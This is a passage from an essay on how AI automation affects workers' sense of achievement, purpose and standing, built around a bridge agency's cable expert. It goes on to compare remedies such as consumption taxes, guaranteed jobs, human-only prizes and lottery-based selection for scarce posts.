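When a machine takes over a whole job, the worker can no longer achieve anything in it. For people who keep their jobs and work with machines, the effect depends on their role. Workers who maintain the machines are like a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. Workers who carry out a machine's instructions, such as warehouse staff who walk a route chosen by an algorithm, lose the creative part of the job. Supervisors keep more of the creative work, but even AlphaGo's designers did not work out its winning moves. In all these roles, people contribute less directly to the valuable result.

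Automation usually reduces workers' effort too, since saving effort is much of its purpose. An Uber driver, for example, no longer has to look for customers or plan the route. Drivers may work longer hours, but if that is because their pay has fallen, Danaher and Nyholm don't think the extra hours make the work a greater achievement. Automation affects the fourth condition least. It may leave people with fewer jobs to choose from, but many workers already have little choice.

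The trouble with this argument is that tools have always saved effort and done part of the work. An astronomer who discovers a moon through a telescope has achieved something, although nobody could have seen the moon without it. A bridge is still an achievement when 200 people build it. Danaher and Nyholm accept that teams can achieve things, provided that people can trace the result to individual members' efforts. But when engineers share a job, each part is the achievement of at least one of them, whereas a part done by an AI system may be nobody's achievement.

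Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, tests the argument with two imaginary cases. A miracle healer cures any illness by touch, and a company then sells a device that lets anyone do the same. Neither the healer nor the device's users achieve much, because healing takes them no effort. But a doctor who uses AI to diagnose cancer still has to choose a treatment and help a frightened patient through it, because diagnosis is only one step towards a cure.

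Scripter thinks AI can also create achievements. A rural doctor may catch cancers that only specialists used to find, which he calls "achievement spread". Economists who once struggled with calculations now leave them to software and spend the time designing better statistical models, which he calls an "achievement swap". He accepts that some achievements will disappear, but says no one has shown that work as a whole will offer fewer.

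This is a good reply to the broader claim, but it doesn't help the people who lose. Suppose the cable expert used to find 18 dangerous faults a year, and ten technicians with the AI system now find eight each. More people are doing something valuable and the region is much safer, but the achievement has passed from the expert to the technicians. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might welcome that if the technicians previously had less satisfying jobs.

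How much the technicians have achieved depends on whether their own skill explains the results. Noticing that the system has misidentified a shadow as rust is difficult, so a technician who does it has achieved much more than one who takes whatever photographs the system specifies and signs the report.

Scripter also thinks the warehouse workers have lost autonomy. He doubts they have lost an achievement, since choosing a path between shelves was never much of one. The distinction affects what an employer owes them, because harder tasks might restore achievement, but only a say over how they work would restore autonomy.

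### If somebody else would have done it

The cable expert has lost purpose as well as achievement. Gans's model leaves open whether a contribution really means less when a machine could have made it.

The argument for this is that a contribution matters because of the difference it makes, and it makes none when an equally good substitute is ready. *All Play and No Work?* applies this to research and art, and concludes that the mere existence of more capable AI would undermine the value of human work in both. Cordasco and Véliz give the example of a radiologist who is proud of detecting breast cancer early. Once a machine does this better, she no longer serves her goal by doing it herself, and she may feel obliged to campaign for the machine's use. If the government banned the machine to protect her job, she would know that she held the job as a favour. She could keep her pride by persuading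 herself that the machine is worse than it is, but Cordasco and Véliz think self-esteem has value in itself only when it rests on true beliefs.

A rescue is the best counterexample to the idea that having a substitute makes an act meaningless. A man swims out to a drowning child and brings her back, while a second swimmer, just as strong, stands on the bank ready to jump in. The child would have lived either way, but the first man saved her, and her parents are right to thank him. If a substitute took away the meaning of a rescue, every extra lifeguard on a beach would make the others' work less meaningful.

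The counterexample works because the second swimmer would have done no better. If a lifeguard with a boat could have reached the child in half the time, and the man waved her away so that he could be the rescuer, he would deserve blame. A nurse would face a less dramatic version of this choice if 4 per cent of the wounds she dressed became infected, compared with 2 per cent of those a machine dressed. If she insisted on dressing 1,000 wounds by hand, about 20 patients would get an infection they could have avoided. But when she sits with a patient who can't sleep, she has comforted that patient, even if a colleague would have been just as kind.

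A parent is harder to replace than either of them. A machine might read a bedtime story with better voices, but the child wants their own parent to read it, so the machine can't provide the same thing. Unlike inspecting flood gates, most friendships are like this too.

So a substitute that is only as good as the person doesn't necessarily make their contribution less meaningful, whatever they feel about it. A better substitute does make it less meaningful if people could use it, unless part of the value lies in who does the work. People who enjoy the activity itself also have less to lose. Cordasco and Véliz point out that a mountaineer still enjoys the climb even though a helicopter could have taken her to the top. Whether the cable expert is more like the rescuer or the radiologist depends on how often the system is wrong about cables.

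### Wanting to be of use

A rescuer who wished the second swimmer had stayed at home would be wishing the child into greater danger. Wanting to be of use is different from wanting others to be in need. Most firefighters hope nobody's house catches fire, but want to be there if one does. A firefighter who hopes for fires wants people to be in need, and so does an engineer who keeps his notes on the pumping station secret so that colleagues have to keep asking him. Harsanyi's exclusion fits both the firefighter who hopes for fires and the engineer well.

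One way to tell the two wishes apart is to ask whether the person would be glad, on the whole, if the need disappeared. The grandfather whose Tuesday school run has ended can be glad that the bus is safe and still miss the walk. Missing it isn't selfish, and his family has good reason to find another time for him to see the children, though not to cancel the bus.

### Whether people can find the same goods elsewhere

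Some philosophers think people can replace most of what they lose. John Danaher argued in 2017 that people already find excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary activities, and that many would be better off without paid work because so much of it is bad for them. Susskind thinks people find meaning in their jobs partly because they spend most of their time there. Cordasco and Véliz recommend playing games and trying to become an excellent friend, relative and citizen.

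In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) accepts that people could live meaningful lives without jobs, but doubts that those who lose theirs in the next few years will manage it easily. While most people still work, those who don't may look like failures to others and to themselves. People also build their commitments over many years and can't just decide to have new ones. If self-driving lorries suddenly replaced truckers, those who loved life on the road would lose an identity as well as a job, and having a good choir nearby wouldn't make singing matter to them in the same way. Scripter suspects a universal basic income will be necessary, but it would replace only their wages.

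Scripter is convincing about people in mid-career, but much less so about those who haven't started a career. A 58-year-old cable expert who has studied corrosion for 30 years may never care as much about anything else, while a 24-year-old recruit can still become attached to different work. Danaher could therefore be right about the recruit and wrong about the expert. Scripter's argument also shows only that people suffer a real loss, and that doesn't by itself make causing the loss wrong. He is sympathetic to slowing AI down, but delay would also harm the people whom AI could help in the meantime.

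### Sorting the agency's losses

The director can ask four questions about each loss:

1. Has the person lost anything besides being ahead of others?
2. Could the person have it back only if somebody else did worse or went without help?
3. Do colleagues still treat the person as an equal whose work is worth doing?
4. Did the person build a life around what they lost, and could they realistically turn to something else?

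If someone has lost only a lead over others, the director can accept the loss. If restoring what someone lost would harm others, the director shouldn't prevent the loss, but may owe compensation to a person who built a life around what they lost. The director should prevent losses that the agency could avoid without making anyone less safe, and any loss of equal respect.

| Loss at the agency | Verdict | Where the theories disagree |
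|---|---|---|
| The best engineer's lead shrinks because others improve | Accept | Egalitarians welcome it and Harsanyi would ignore any envy, but Nozick would expect her self-esteem to suffer |
| Colleagues stop asking the cable expert because the system gives better answers | Compensate | Cordasco and Véliz see other good sources of self-esteem, but Scripter doubts that the expert could easily use them |
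| Engineers have to follow the system even where their own judgment is as good | Prevent | Danaher and Nyholm would emphasise lost achievement, and Scripter lost autonomy |
| Colleagues treat an engineer as if she no longer mattered | Prevent | Rawls would object to the damage to her self-respect, and Cass to her exclusion even if her self-respect survives |

The verdict on the cable expert depends on the system being better than the expert. If a year of inspections shows that the system misses as many dangerous cables as the expert does, colleagues could go back to asking the expert without putting anybody at greater risk, and the director would have good reason to prevent the loss.

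## Choosing how to protect standing and purpose

The director now has to prevent some losses and compensate for others without making the region's bridges less safe. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale, and they can tax spending on status contests or guarantee people jobs. Employers can change what they rank and how publicly they do it, or keep some contests for humans. Developers can build AI systems that leave part of the work to people.

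### Taxing the contest

Frank compares positional spending to pollution. A factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream, and a household that builds a bigger house makes the neighbours' houses look smaller.

Suppose ten similar households each consider an extension that costs 10. The extra space is worth 4 to a household, and having a bigger house than the neighbours is worth another 8. When one household builds, the other nine lose 8 between them. Each household gains 2 by building, so all ten build. Their gains and losses in standing then cancel out, and each has paid 10 for space worth 4. If the government taxes each extension by 8, the amount the neighbours lose, the price rises to 18 and these households don't build. A family with new twins, for whom the space is worth 12, would still build, and should, because the space is worth more to them than it costs to build.

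No government could work out the neighbours' loss for every purchase, so Frank proposes a steeply progressive tax on everything a household spends. FEPS, a European think tank, explains that families would report their income and savings and pay tax on the difference. At a marginal rate of 50 per cent, a couple who added 20,000 to the cost of their wedding would owe another 10,000. If other couples also spent less, a cheaper wedding could feel just as special. In a later essay, Frank (2025) connects tax changes with public investment in care. He thinks voters resist paying for care because they expect to miss the things they would have bought. If much of that spending only keeps up with other people's, they would miss it less than they expect.

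Frank cites the growth of the median new American house from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the growth that standard theories predict. He thinks the richest people built bigger houses, those just below them followed, and so on down. Cheaper mortgages might also explain some of the growth. Luttmer found that people are less happy when their neighbours earn more. This supports the idea that spending harms others, but it doesn't show that a tax would reduce the harm.

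Critics say the tax would also discourage useful spending. In *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, McClure and Lee (2024) argue that Frank overlooks how often capitalism turns luxuries into necessities. If the first buyers of an expensive new product pay for its development, taxing them heavily could delay the cheap version.

A more serious problem is that people can shift their competition for status to things the government doesn't tax. A tax on spending might reduce competition for houses but not for senior jobs, because, as Tyssedal notes, candidates get those through qualifications. The tax also exempts savings, so rich people could compete over who owns the most, as Trammell expects. If spending on weddings and cars fell while working hours or applications to elite universities rose, that would be a sign that the competition had shifted.

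Nobody at the agency can buy a head post, so a tax would make little difference. The director could instead limit the contest itself, by accepting only one report per engineer for the prize and at most two pages per application for the posts. In the earlier model of ten equal rivals, AI halved the effort needed per unit of output, and everyone doubled their output to 18 units. If a rule had capped output at 9 units, each rival would have put in 4.5 units of effort instead of 9 and still had a 10 per cent chance of winning. Real engineers would probably use some of the saved time to polish their one report, so the saving would be smaller.

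### More rankings, and fewer public ones

In *Dunbar's Function* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people now compare themselves with far too many others. A typical hunter-gatherer band had 30 to 50 members, so it was easier for someone to be the best at something important. Today the media constantly show people the richest and most attractive of several billion. Smaller groups would let more people be the best at something. A country of 40 million people divided into groups of 40 would have a million people who were the best in their group at mending roofs, though this would help only if they didn't compare themselves with the best in other groups.

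Yudkowsky also explains why inventing new specialisms is a poor substitute. He calls a specialism natural if it would exist even if the field weren't overcrowded. Newton could specialise in physics, but nobody today could master all of it, so physicists have to divide it up. It would be easier to become the best at an invented specialism, such as playing tennis with a football, but few people would care.

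Cable corrosion made sense as a specialism at the agency because no engineer had time to master cables, pumps and tunnels. A system that knows about all three removes much of the reason to divide them up, which is a problem for the cable expert. The director should therefore look for work that still takes a person years to learn and that colleagues already respect, such as dealing with difficult contractors or training recruits. A prize for the neatest diagrams would probably fail, and a clear sign of failure would be that hardly anyone could name the winner a year later.

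Publicising a ranking less may also help. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told randomly chosen employees of the University of California about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied, while those who earned more did not become more satisfied. The experiment concerned pay, not skill, but it suggests that hiding a ranking can prevent dissatisfaction among people near the bottom without making those near the top much less satisfied.

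Secrecy can also do harm. Keeping salaries secret can hide unfair pay, and a recruit who doesn't know who is good at what may ask the wrong person about a dangerous crack. The agency could publish an alphabetical list of who knows about what, and tell each engineer privately whether their work meets the required standard. The engineers might still publicly rank one another by who gets invited to the director's meetings.

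### Contests and labels for humans only

Creative fields have begun to write rules like the ban on computer help in chess tournaments, though most of these rules allow some AI. In 2023 the Recording Academy decided that only human creators could win Grammys. Musicians may still use AI if the human contribution is meaningful. In 2025 the US Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books whose authors declare that they wrote the text themselves. Authors may use minor help such as spell-checking.

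The Grammy rule restricts who can win, while the Authors Guild's mark lets readers decide how much human authorship matters to them. The experiments with art prints and short stories suggest that people pay extra for human work mainly when it is unique. If so, labels will help painters more than novelists.

Both kinds of rule depend on knowing who did the work, and expert judges evidently can't always tell whether an image is a photograph or AI-generated. In 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image, then revealed how he had made it and refused the prize. The next year Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of another contest. It won an award, but the organisers disqualified it after he told them it was real.

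AI-writing detectors can flag honest people's work. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated. Even a much better detector would flag some honest entrants in a large contest that bans AI. Suppose 1,000 people enter and 50 use AI. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would flag 45 cheats and 19 honest entrants, so about three in ten of those flagged would be innocent.

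Supervision is more reliable, but it only suits short tasks, such as an afternoon of chess. Nobody can watch a novelist for two years, so organisers could instead ask for drafts or interview the winners about their work. A rule isn't working if winners can't explain what they wrote, or if honest writers feel they have to film themselves typing.

The agency could decide who wins its prize by giving all 40 engineers the same faulty pump to diagnose for half a day without the system. This would take 160 working hours a year and would make clear that the prize rewards the winner's own skill. The same rule would be wrong for real inspections, because an engineer working without the system could miss a fault and leave a cable unsafe.

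### A guaranteed job in Gramatneusiedl

Most people will never win a prize, but if they lose their work, they may miss having a reason to get up in the morning. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to everyone in the municipality of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. The municipality includes Marienthal, the village that Jahoda and her colleagues studied after its factory closed.

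Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the programme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. Participants had about eight weeks of training. Some then took subsidised jobs with private employers, but most of those who found work joined a new social enterprise, where they did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation for at least the minimum wage for their occupation. Participants could turn down a job and keep their benefits, but nobody who was offered one after the training turned it down.

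To measure the effects, Kasy and Lehner paired similar people among the first 62 participants and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early group had started work. The table gives some of the results on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Outcome | Early group | Waiting group | Clear difference? |
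|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Having enough to do | 0.67 | 0.56 | Borderline |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | No |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | No |

"Social recognition" was measured by asking people whether their friends valued them, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone valued their work. "Collective purpose" was measured by asking whether they made a meaningful contribution and felt like a valuable part of society. This measure comes closest to purpose, but its rise could easily be chance because only 43 people answered.

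A year later, participants rated their social status at 0.61, compared with 0.47 among similar unemployed people in nearby towns. Much of that gap existed before the waiting group started work, so the promise of a job may have raised how people saw their own status. But only about three in ten people in the other towns completed the survey, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiment.

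Over the whole programme, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 in the other towns, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that other workers lost jobs. Public spending per person rose by 28 per cent, from €850 to €1,092 a month. In the experiment, participants' incomes also rose by about €390 a month. Since nobody received the same money without a job, the study can't separate the effect of working from the effect of higher income. The experiment in Bangladesh, which made that comparison, suggests work itself probably helped.

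### Whether a guaranteed job makes anyone needed

People's Policy Project's *Only 1 in 3 Americans Work Full Time* (2018) argues that a job guarantee, by design, requires tasks that a community can do without. Workers might then end up in unpleasant, unnecessary jobs that make them less happy than a decent benefit would.

Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, adds that guaranteeing a job may destroy the esteem it should bring. He compares esteem to romantic love, which people want a partner to give freely, not out of duty. Similarly, other people may see a guaranteed job as a handout. Desmond admits that this is partly conjecture. His evidence comes from studies of preferential hiring, in which others sometimes assumed that the people hired were incompetent.

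He also reports the philosopher Gregory Kavka's replies that a guaranteed job may bring more self-esteem than no job, and that people probably judge workers more by what they do than by how they were hired. Arneson (1990) likewise defends guaranteed jobs against the claim that people must earn their living on the open market to keep their self-respect. The Austrian results fit these replies better than they fit Desmond's conjecture, since participants' sense of their own status did not fall, though the study didn't measure the neighbours' opinions.

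Being needed is separate from being esteemed. An employer can create a job for the worker's sake and still give the worker something useful to do. In Gramatneusiedl, two participants looked after the animals, house and garden of an animal therapy association, which allowed it to help more children. The association would have done worse without them, so it needed them. If the enterprise had paid them to dig holes and fill them in, nobody would have needed them, whatever they earned. A supervisor can spot useless jobs by checking whether anyone outside the programme notices when a worker is away.

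Desmond would rather combine a basic income with a right to contribute, meaning opportunities to do useful unpaid work. He argues that esteem, self-development and being needed come from the contribution, not the wage. When Jacobs asked workers what they would do with a guaranteed income if they could no longer do their job, 57 per cent of intrinsic workers and 51 per cent of community workers chose volunteering or caring for others. But Enke found that people use pay to judge how much a job contributes, so unpaid work may earn less respect than equally useful paid work.

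The agency could pay the cable expert to check the system's inspections for a year. This would be useful work if the system makes mistakes that the expert can find. If the expert found none all year, continuing the job would mainly be a kindness, and the expert would probably realise it.

### Inventing purposes

If a machine were better at everything, such jobs would meet fewer real needs. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a rich society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture and don't need its humans, although the humans need to be needed. When people want something, the Minds provide it instead of telling them to work it out themselves.

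Banks's characters find purpose in helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this fails because the superintelligent Minds could do that work better and faster, and he dismisses "cute little roles" that exist only to supply meaning. He adds that preventing suffering can't provide lasting meaning, because one day there may be no victims left. He proposes keeping superintelligences out of the field where humans make their own future, or giving human-level minds different emotions. He would still like people to grow gradually into greater intelligence.

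The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more hopeful about invented purposes. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world in which machines outdo people at leisure as well as work. If a machine could painlessly put knowledge in someone's head, studying books to acquire it would be "just masochism", as Udell puts it in *David Udell's Shortform*. Bostrom suggests that people could still adopt goals that count only if they reach them by their own efforts. Golfers already do this when they use clubs to get the ball to the hole, although carrying it would be quicker. Some traditions would also still need people, because they consist of people taking part.

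Yudkowsky and Bostrom are both partly right. An invented goal works in golf because every player knows it is arbitrary and has agreed to it, but it doesn't work for a bridge inspection, which people value for its result. The agency can therefore set up contests for its engineers, but inventing reasons to consult them would not make their advice needed.

### An AI system that coaches or refers

An AI system could still leave people some of the real work, for example by coaching them instead of doing it for them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students different kinds of AI help with mathematics. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without AI than students who had had no chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

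So coaching can protect skill, and with it the chance of achieving something. But it may do nothing for the cable expert, because colleagues who learn about cables from an AI need the expert even less than colleagues who only copy its answers.

To protect the expert's role, the system would have to send people to the expert. If it referred 40 of the 160 weekly questions it had taken over, each engineer would answer two a week instead of one. At 20 minutes a question, this would take about 13 hours of the agency's time each week. That might be worthwhile if the conversations trained recruits or caught the system's mistakes, but referring questions would be indefensible in an emergency, such as a flood gate jamming at three in the morning.

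Withholding help most harms people who can't get it elsewhere. If an AI will only coach, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer loses more than a landlord who can. An engineer with dyslexia may want a clearly written report, not a lesson in writing. A system that refuses such requests for the user's own good is paternalistic, and it may be wrong about what that good is.

Letting people choose their own limits on AI help avoids most of the paternalism of imposing them. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT that guides students with questions, and students can switch it off. But individual choice won't save the expert's role. Each engineer saves time by asking the system, but the colleague they would have asked is then needed less. The engineers could agree to take certain questions to one another first. Because a bridge failure would harm the public, the agreement should cover only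 questions where a delay or a worse answer would endanger nobody.

Whatever the rule, the system should be open about it. It can tell an engineer that it is able to answer but that the agency wants recruits to ask the cable expert first. If it pretended not to know, the expert would be proud of a need that didn't exist, and Cordasco and Véliz would deny that such pride has value in itself. The pretence would also be dangerous, because the agency has to know what the system can do before deciding which inspections to trust it with. Engineers would probably discover the pretence soon, since any of them could ask another system the same question. Colleagues might then doubt the system's honest refusals too, and the expert might wonder which of their colleagues' questions had really needed an expert.

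### The agency's options

The prize is the easiest of the three goods to protect, because the agency invented it and can change its rules. The director can make the contest for the two head posts less wasteful, but can't make the posts less scarce. Colleagues will keep asking one another for help only where a person still has something to offer, so the director should first find out where the system is weak.

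| Measure | The prize | The head posts | Being the person colleagues ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the contest, in place of a tax | Accept one report per engineer | Accept two pages per application | No use, since the expert lost the questions to a machine |
| More rankings, and fewer public ones | Add prizes only for work colleagues already respect | Other respected roles may ease the competition | List who knows what, without ranking them |
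| Human-only contests and labels | Hold a supervised exercise without the system | Interview candidates without the system | Mark advice that a colleague has checked, but don't ban the system |
| Guaranteed work | No use, since a guaranteed prize honours nobody | No use, since there are only two posts | Pay experts to train recruits and check the system while this helps someone |
| AI that leaves room for people | Let engineers choose coaching before the contest | Let candidates practise decisions with a coach | Openly refer questions that are neither urgent nor critical to safety |

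## Choosing a rule for handing out scarce roles

Limiting applications for the head posts to two pages saves time, but the director still needs a selection rule, which is a principle for deciding who gets a scarce role. The director could appoint the most able candidates, draw lots among all who are good enough, let everyone take a turn, hold an election, take whoever accepts the lowest salary, or choose the people who need the posts most.

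### Six ways to fill a post

| Rule | Quality of the person chosen | Effort wasted in competing | What losers can conclude | Openness to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit ranking | Highest, if the panel can measure ability | High, because any extra polish may help | Others seemed better | Candidates can court the panel |
| Lottery above a threshold | Slightly lower if the pool is close, much lower if it is wide | Low once a candidate is sure to pass, but more people may apply | Bad luck, for those who passed | A friend on the panel can get someone into the draw but can't make them win |
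| Rotation | Average | Almost none | Their turn will come | Low, though people may dodge a difficult year |
| Election | Depends on what voters know and want | Time spent campaigning | Colleagues preferred someone else | Promises and traded votes |
| Price | Unrelated to ability | Little, since the agency keeps the money | Others could afford more | Low, but it favours people with savings |
| Need | Unrelated to ability | Time spent proving hardship | Others needed it more | High, because people can exaggerate |

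With one-year terms, rotation would make each of the 40 engineers head once in 20 years. Barbara Goodwin, quoted in *Rotation; The Stabilizer of Random Selection* (2020), argued that rotating public offices would undermine elites and spread political knowledge. At the agency, rotation would teach everyone how the budget works, but the region would eventually get the worst manager of the 40.

An election uses what colleagues know about one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023), Plato thought governing took skills ordinary people lacked, and he compared elected leaders to squabbling sailors on a ship that needed a trained pilot. Engineers know more about the agency's work than Plato's citizens knew about government, but they may vote for whichever head would demand the least of them.

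Choosing by need requires a lot of prying into candidates' lives. Carey (2024), in *Justice in Hiring*, imagines one candidate who could use a job to move to their partner's city and start a family, and another who could use it to get affordable healthcare. To choose between them by need, a panel would have to judge whose life the job would improve more.

### Different goods, different rules

The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that no single rule suits every good, because the right rule depends on what a good means to the people who share it. According to Ronald Dworkin's review in The New York Review of Books, Walzer found that his own society distributes medicine according to need, honours according to desert, higher education according to talent, and jobs according to what the employer requires. Walzer worried most about people who use success in one sphere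 to win in others, as when rich people buy political office.

On this view, the agency's yearly prize should go to whoever deserves it, so drawing lots for it would be absurd. A post as head of an office should go to someone who will run it well. An hour of the cable expert's time should go to the colleague with the most worrying cable, however junior they are.

In The New York Review of Books, Dworkin objected that justice might require the state to guarantee poor people some medical care without requiring it to abolish the market in medicine. Walzer replied there that some goods may have complex rules and that people's understanding of a good can change. A lottery among candidates above a threshold is a complex rule, since it combines merit with an equal chance.

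AI may also change the head's job. If AI supplies most of the technical judgment, the head will mainly set priorities and settle disputes. That work depends more on colleagues' consent, which strengthens the case for electing the head.

### What losers can conclude

Ranking people by merit can hurt the losers more as it becomes more accurate. In *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, Young (1958) imagined a future Britain that tests everyone's intelligence repeatedly and gives people the positions their scores justify. The book is a satire whose narrator admires the system. He explains that someone who fails once can blame a bad day, but someone who keeps failing has "no ready buttress for his self-regard". In the old class system, a labourer could blame his lack of opportunity.

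Young (2001), in *Down with meritocracy*, complained that Tony Blair, then prime minister, had adopted his word "meritocracy" without seeing that it was meant as a warning. Young thought it sensible to appoint individuals on merit, but he objected to people with one kind of merit becoming a closed class who believe they deserve whatever they can get. He added that education had deprived the working class of its natural leaders by selecting them out of it.

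The philosopher Michael Sandel thinks even a perfectly fair meritocracy would make its winners arrogant and humiliate its losers. He proposes that elite universities reject applicants who could not do the work and draw lots among the rest. He told the Star Tribune that Harvard receives about 57,000 applications for fewer than 2,000 places, and that tens of thousands of the applicants are well qualified. In Times Higher Education, he suggested that sceptics could admit half the students by lottery and half in the usual way, then compare how the two groups do.

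Under such a lottery, qualified applicants who lost could truthfully blame luck. But applicants below the threshold would be rejected on merit alone, so they would have less excuse than they do now. Winners would also gain less prestige. An engineer who became head by lottery would have the authority of the post, but colleagues might be slower to cooperate.

### What the public is owed

The people who drive over the region's bridges have a claim to a competent head, even though they are not competing for the role. Sandel accepts a version of this. According to the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Why Michael Sandel Thinks Universities Should Change Their Admissions Models*, he agrees that a surgeon needs a certain level of merit to operate successfully.

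Some philosophers defend choosing on merit for the candidates' sake too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Miller's view that the best-qualified candidate, if passed over, can legitimately complain of losing the chance to earn rewards that match what they would have contributed. George Sher argues that choosing on merit respects all the applicants, including those who are rejected, as people whose actions can make a difference.

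Carey replies that a well-chosen threshold already covers what an employer owes the public. Among candidates who meet it, he thinks a small gain in quality matters less than each candidate's interest in getting meaningful work, so the employer should usually draw lots. A candidate who has worked to become the best can't complain of broken expectations if the employer announced the rule beforehand. Carey allows exceptions, such as hiring surgeons if small differences in skill have large effects on patients.

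His argument fits the head posts badly and a junior vacancy with 30 competent applicants much better. The twelve applicants for the head posts already work as engineers, so they have less at stake than someone looking for a first job, and a head's mistakes can affect every bridge in the region. A lottery for these posts is acceptable only if it does the public little harm, which depends on how well the agency can tell the candidates apart.

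### Two applicants, 4 points apart

Suppose a panel scores everyone who applies to be head. Each score is the applicant's true ability plus an error, and ability and error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Because they vary equally, the best estimate of the gap in ability between two applicants is half the gap in their scores. If two applicants score 4 points apart, the higher scorer is better by an estimated 2 points.

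This estimate is very uncertain. Among applicants with the same score, ability still has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7 points, so the difference between two applicants has a standard deviation of √(50 + 50) = 10. The lower scorer is the better one if the true gap is more than 2 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, below the estimate, which happens about 42 per cent of the time. Choosing the lower scorer loses 2 points of ability on average, so drawing lots loses 1.

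When AI narrows the differences in people's ability, choosing by lottery sacrifices even less ability. The table shows the effect if AI halves the standard deviation of ability to 5 points while the panel's errors stay the same.

| Gap in scores | Lower scorer is better, before levelling | Average cost of drawing lots | Lower scorer is better, after levelling | Average cost of drawing lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
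| 4 points | 42% | 1 point | 45% | 0.4 points |
| 10 points | 31% | 2.5 points | 38% | 1 point |
| 20 points | 16% | 5 points | 26% | 2 points |

After levelling, the candidates differ less in ability, so error accounts for more of any gap in their scores. But the system may level the reports the engineers write without levelling their ability to run an office. The director should use the right-hand columns only if the candidates have become more alike in the skills a head needs.

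The effect is different if AI makes applications less informative. Suppose ability varies as much as before, but the standard deviation of the scoring errors doubles to 20 because every application now reads well. When two applicants' scores differ by 4 points, drawing lots again lowers the expected ability of the person chosen by only 0.4 points, but the director would do better to improve the test. If the panel always picks the higher scorer of two random applicants, the chosen person's ability is on average 2.5 points above the mean. An interview without AI that brought the standard deviation of the errors back down to 10 would raise this to 4 points.

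The lottery also has to be limited to applicants with close scores. With twelve applicants and the original figures, the two highest scorers are on average 9.7 points better than the typical applicant. If the agency drew two names from the top four, the new heads would on average be 7.2 points better, and if it drew from all twelve, they would be no better than the typical applicant.

None of this shows that a lottery chooses better people. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that a selector who knows how the errors arise can always do at least as well, on average, without drawing lots, which in the example means taking the higher scorer. They argue for randomness when the selector can't trust any model of the errors and wants to guard against the worst case. For instance, a panel might undervalue quiet people without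 realising it. If it always takes the top scorer, a quiet engineer may lose every time, but a lottery gives anyone near the top a chance.

### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have tried this because their panels are unreliable. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study that found 59 per cent of 620 grants awarded in Australia would sometimes have been rejected by different reviewers.

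The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a partial lottery in 2013, and funders such as the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy followed. Most of them reject proposals below a quality threshold and draw lots among all the others. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a narrower lottery, which Goldberg and colleagues describe:

1. It estimates each proposal's quality, with a range of uncertainty around the estimate.
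2. It sets a provisional funding line at the estimate for the last proposal it could afford.
3. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line and rejects those whose whole range is below it.
4. It draws lots among the rest for the remaining money.

The second method suits the head posts better. The agency would appoint anyone who was clearly ahead and draw lots only among candidates the panel couldn't choose between.

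Since 2022 the British Academy's Fellows have checked applications for small research grants against a threshold, which about 60 per cent pass, and the Academy has then chosen among those at random. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. The share of applications from people of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent. The gap between the two shares stayed at about 2 points, so the increase in awards seems to come mostly from who applied. The Academy had no comparison group, and other things may have changed in those years.

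The rise in applications also affects how much effort is wasted. A candidate who is sure to pass the threshold gains nothing from extra polish, so each application should take less time. But with nearly twice as many applicants, the total time falls only if each application takes less than about 55 per cent as long as before. Similarly, if a lottery at the agency cut the work per application from 50 hours to 20, twelve applicants would spend 240 hours instead of 600, but 30 applicants would spend 600 again.

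Rejected applicants seem to mind less when a lottery decides. The Academy's head reported greater acceptance among them, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), though the head of a funder is hardly neutral. In New Zealand, applicants to the lottery scheme favoured it by about two to one, as Wang notes, but people who dislike lotteries may not have applied. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study of a German scheme that drew lots before peer review. The study associated the lottery with more women and a lower estimated cost.

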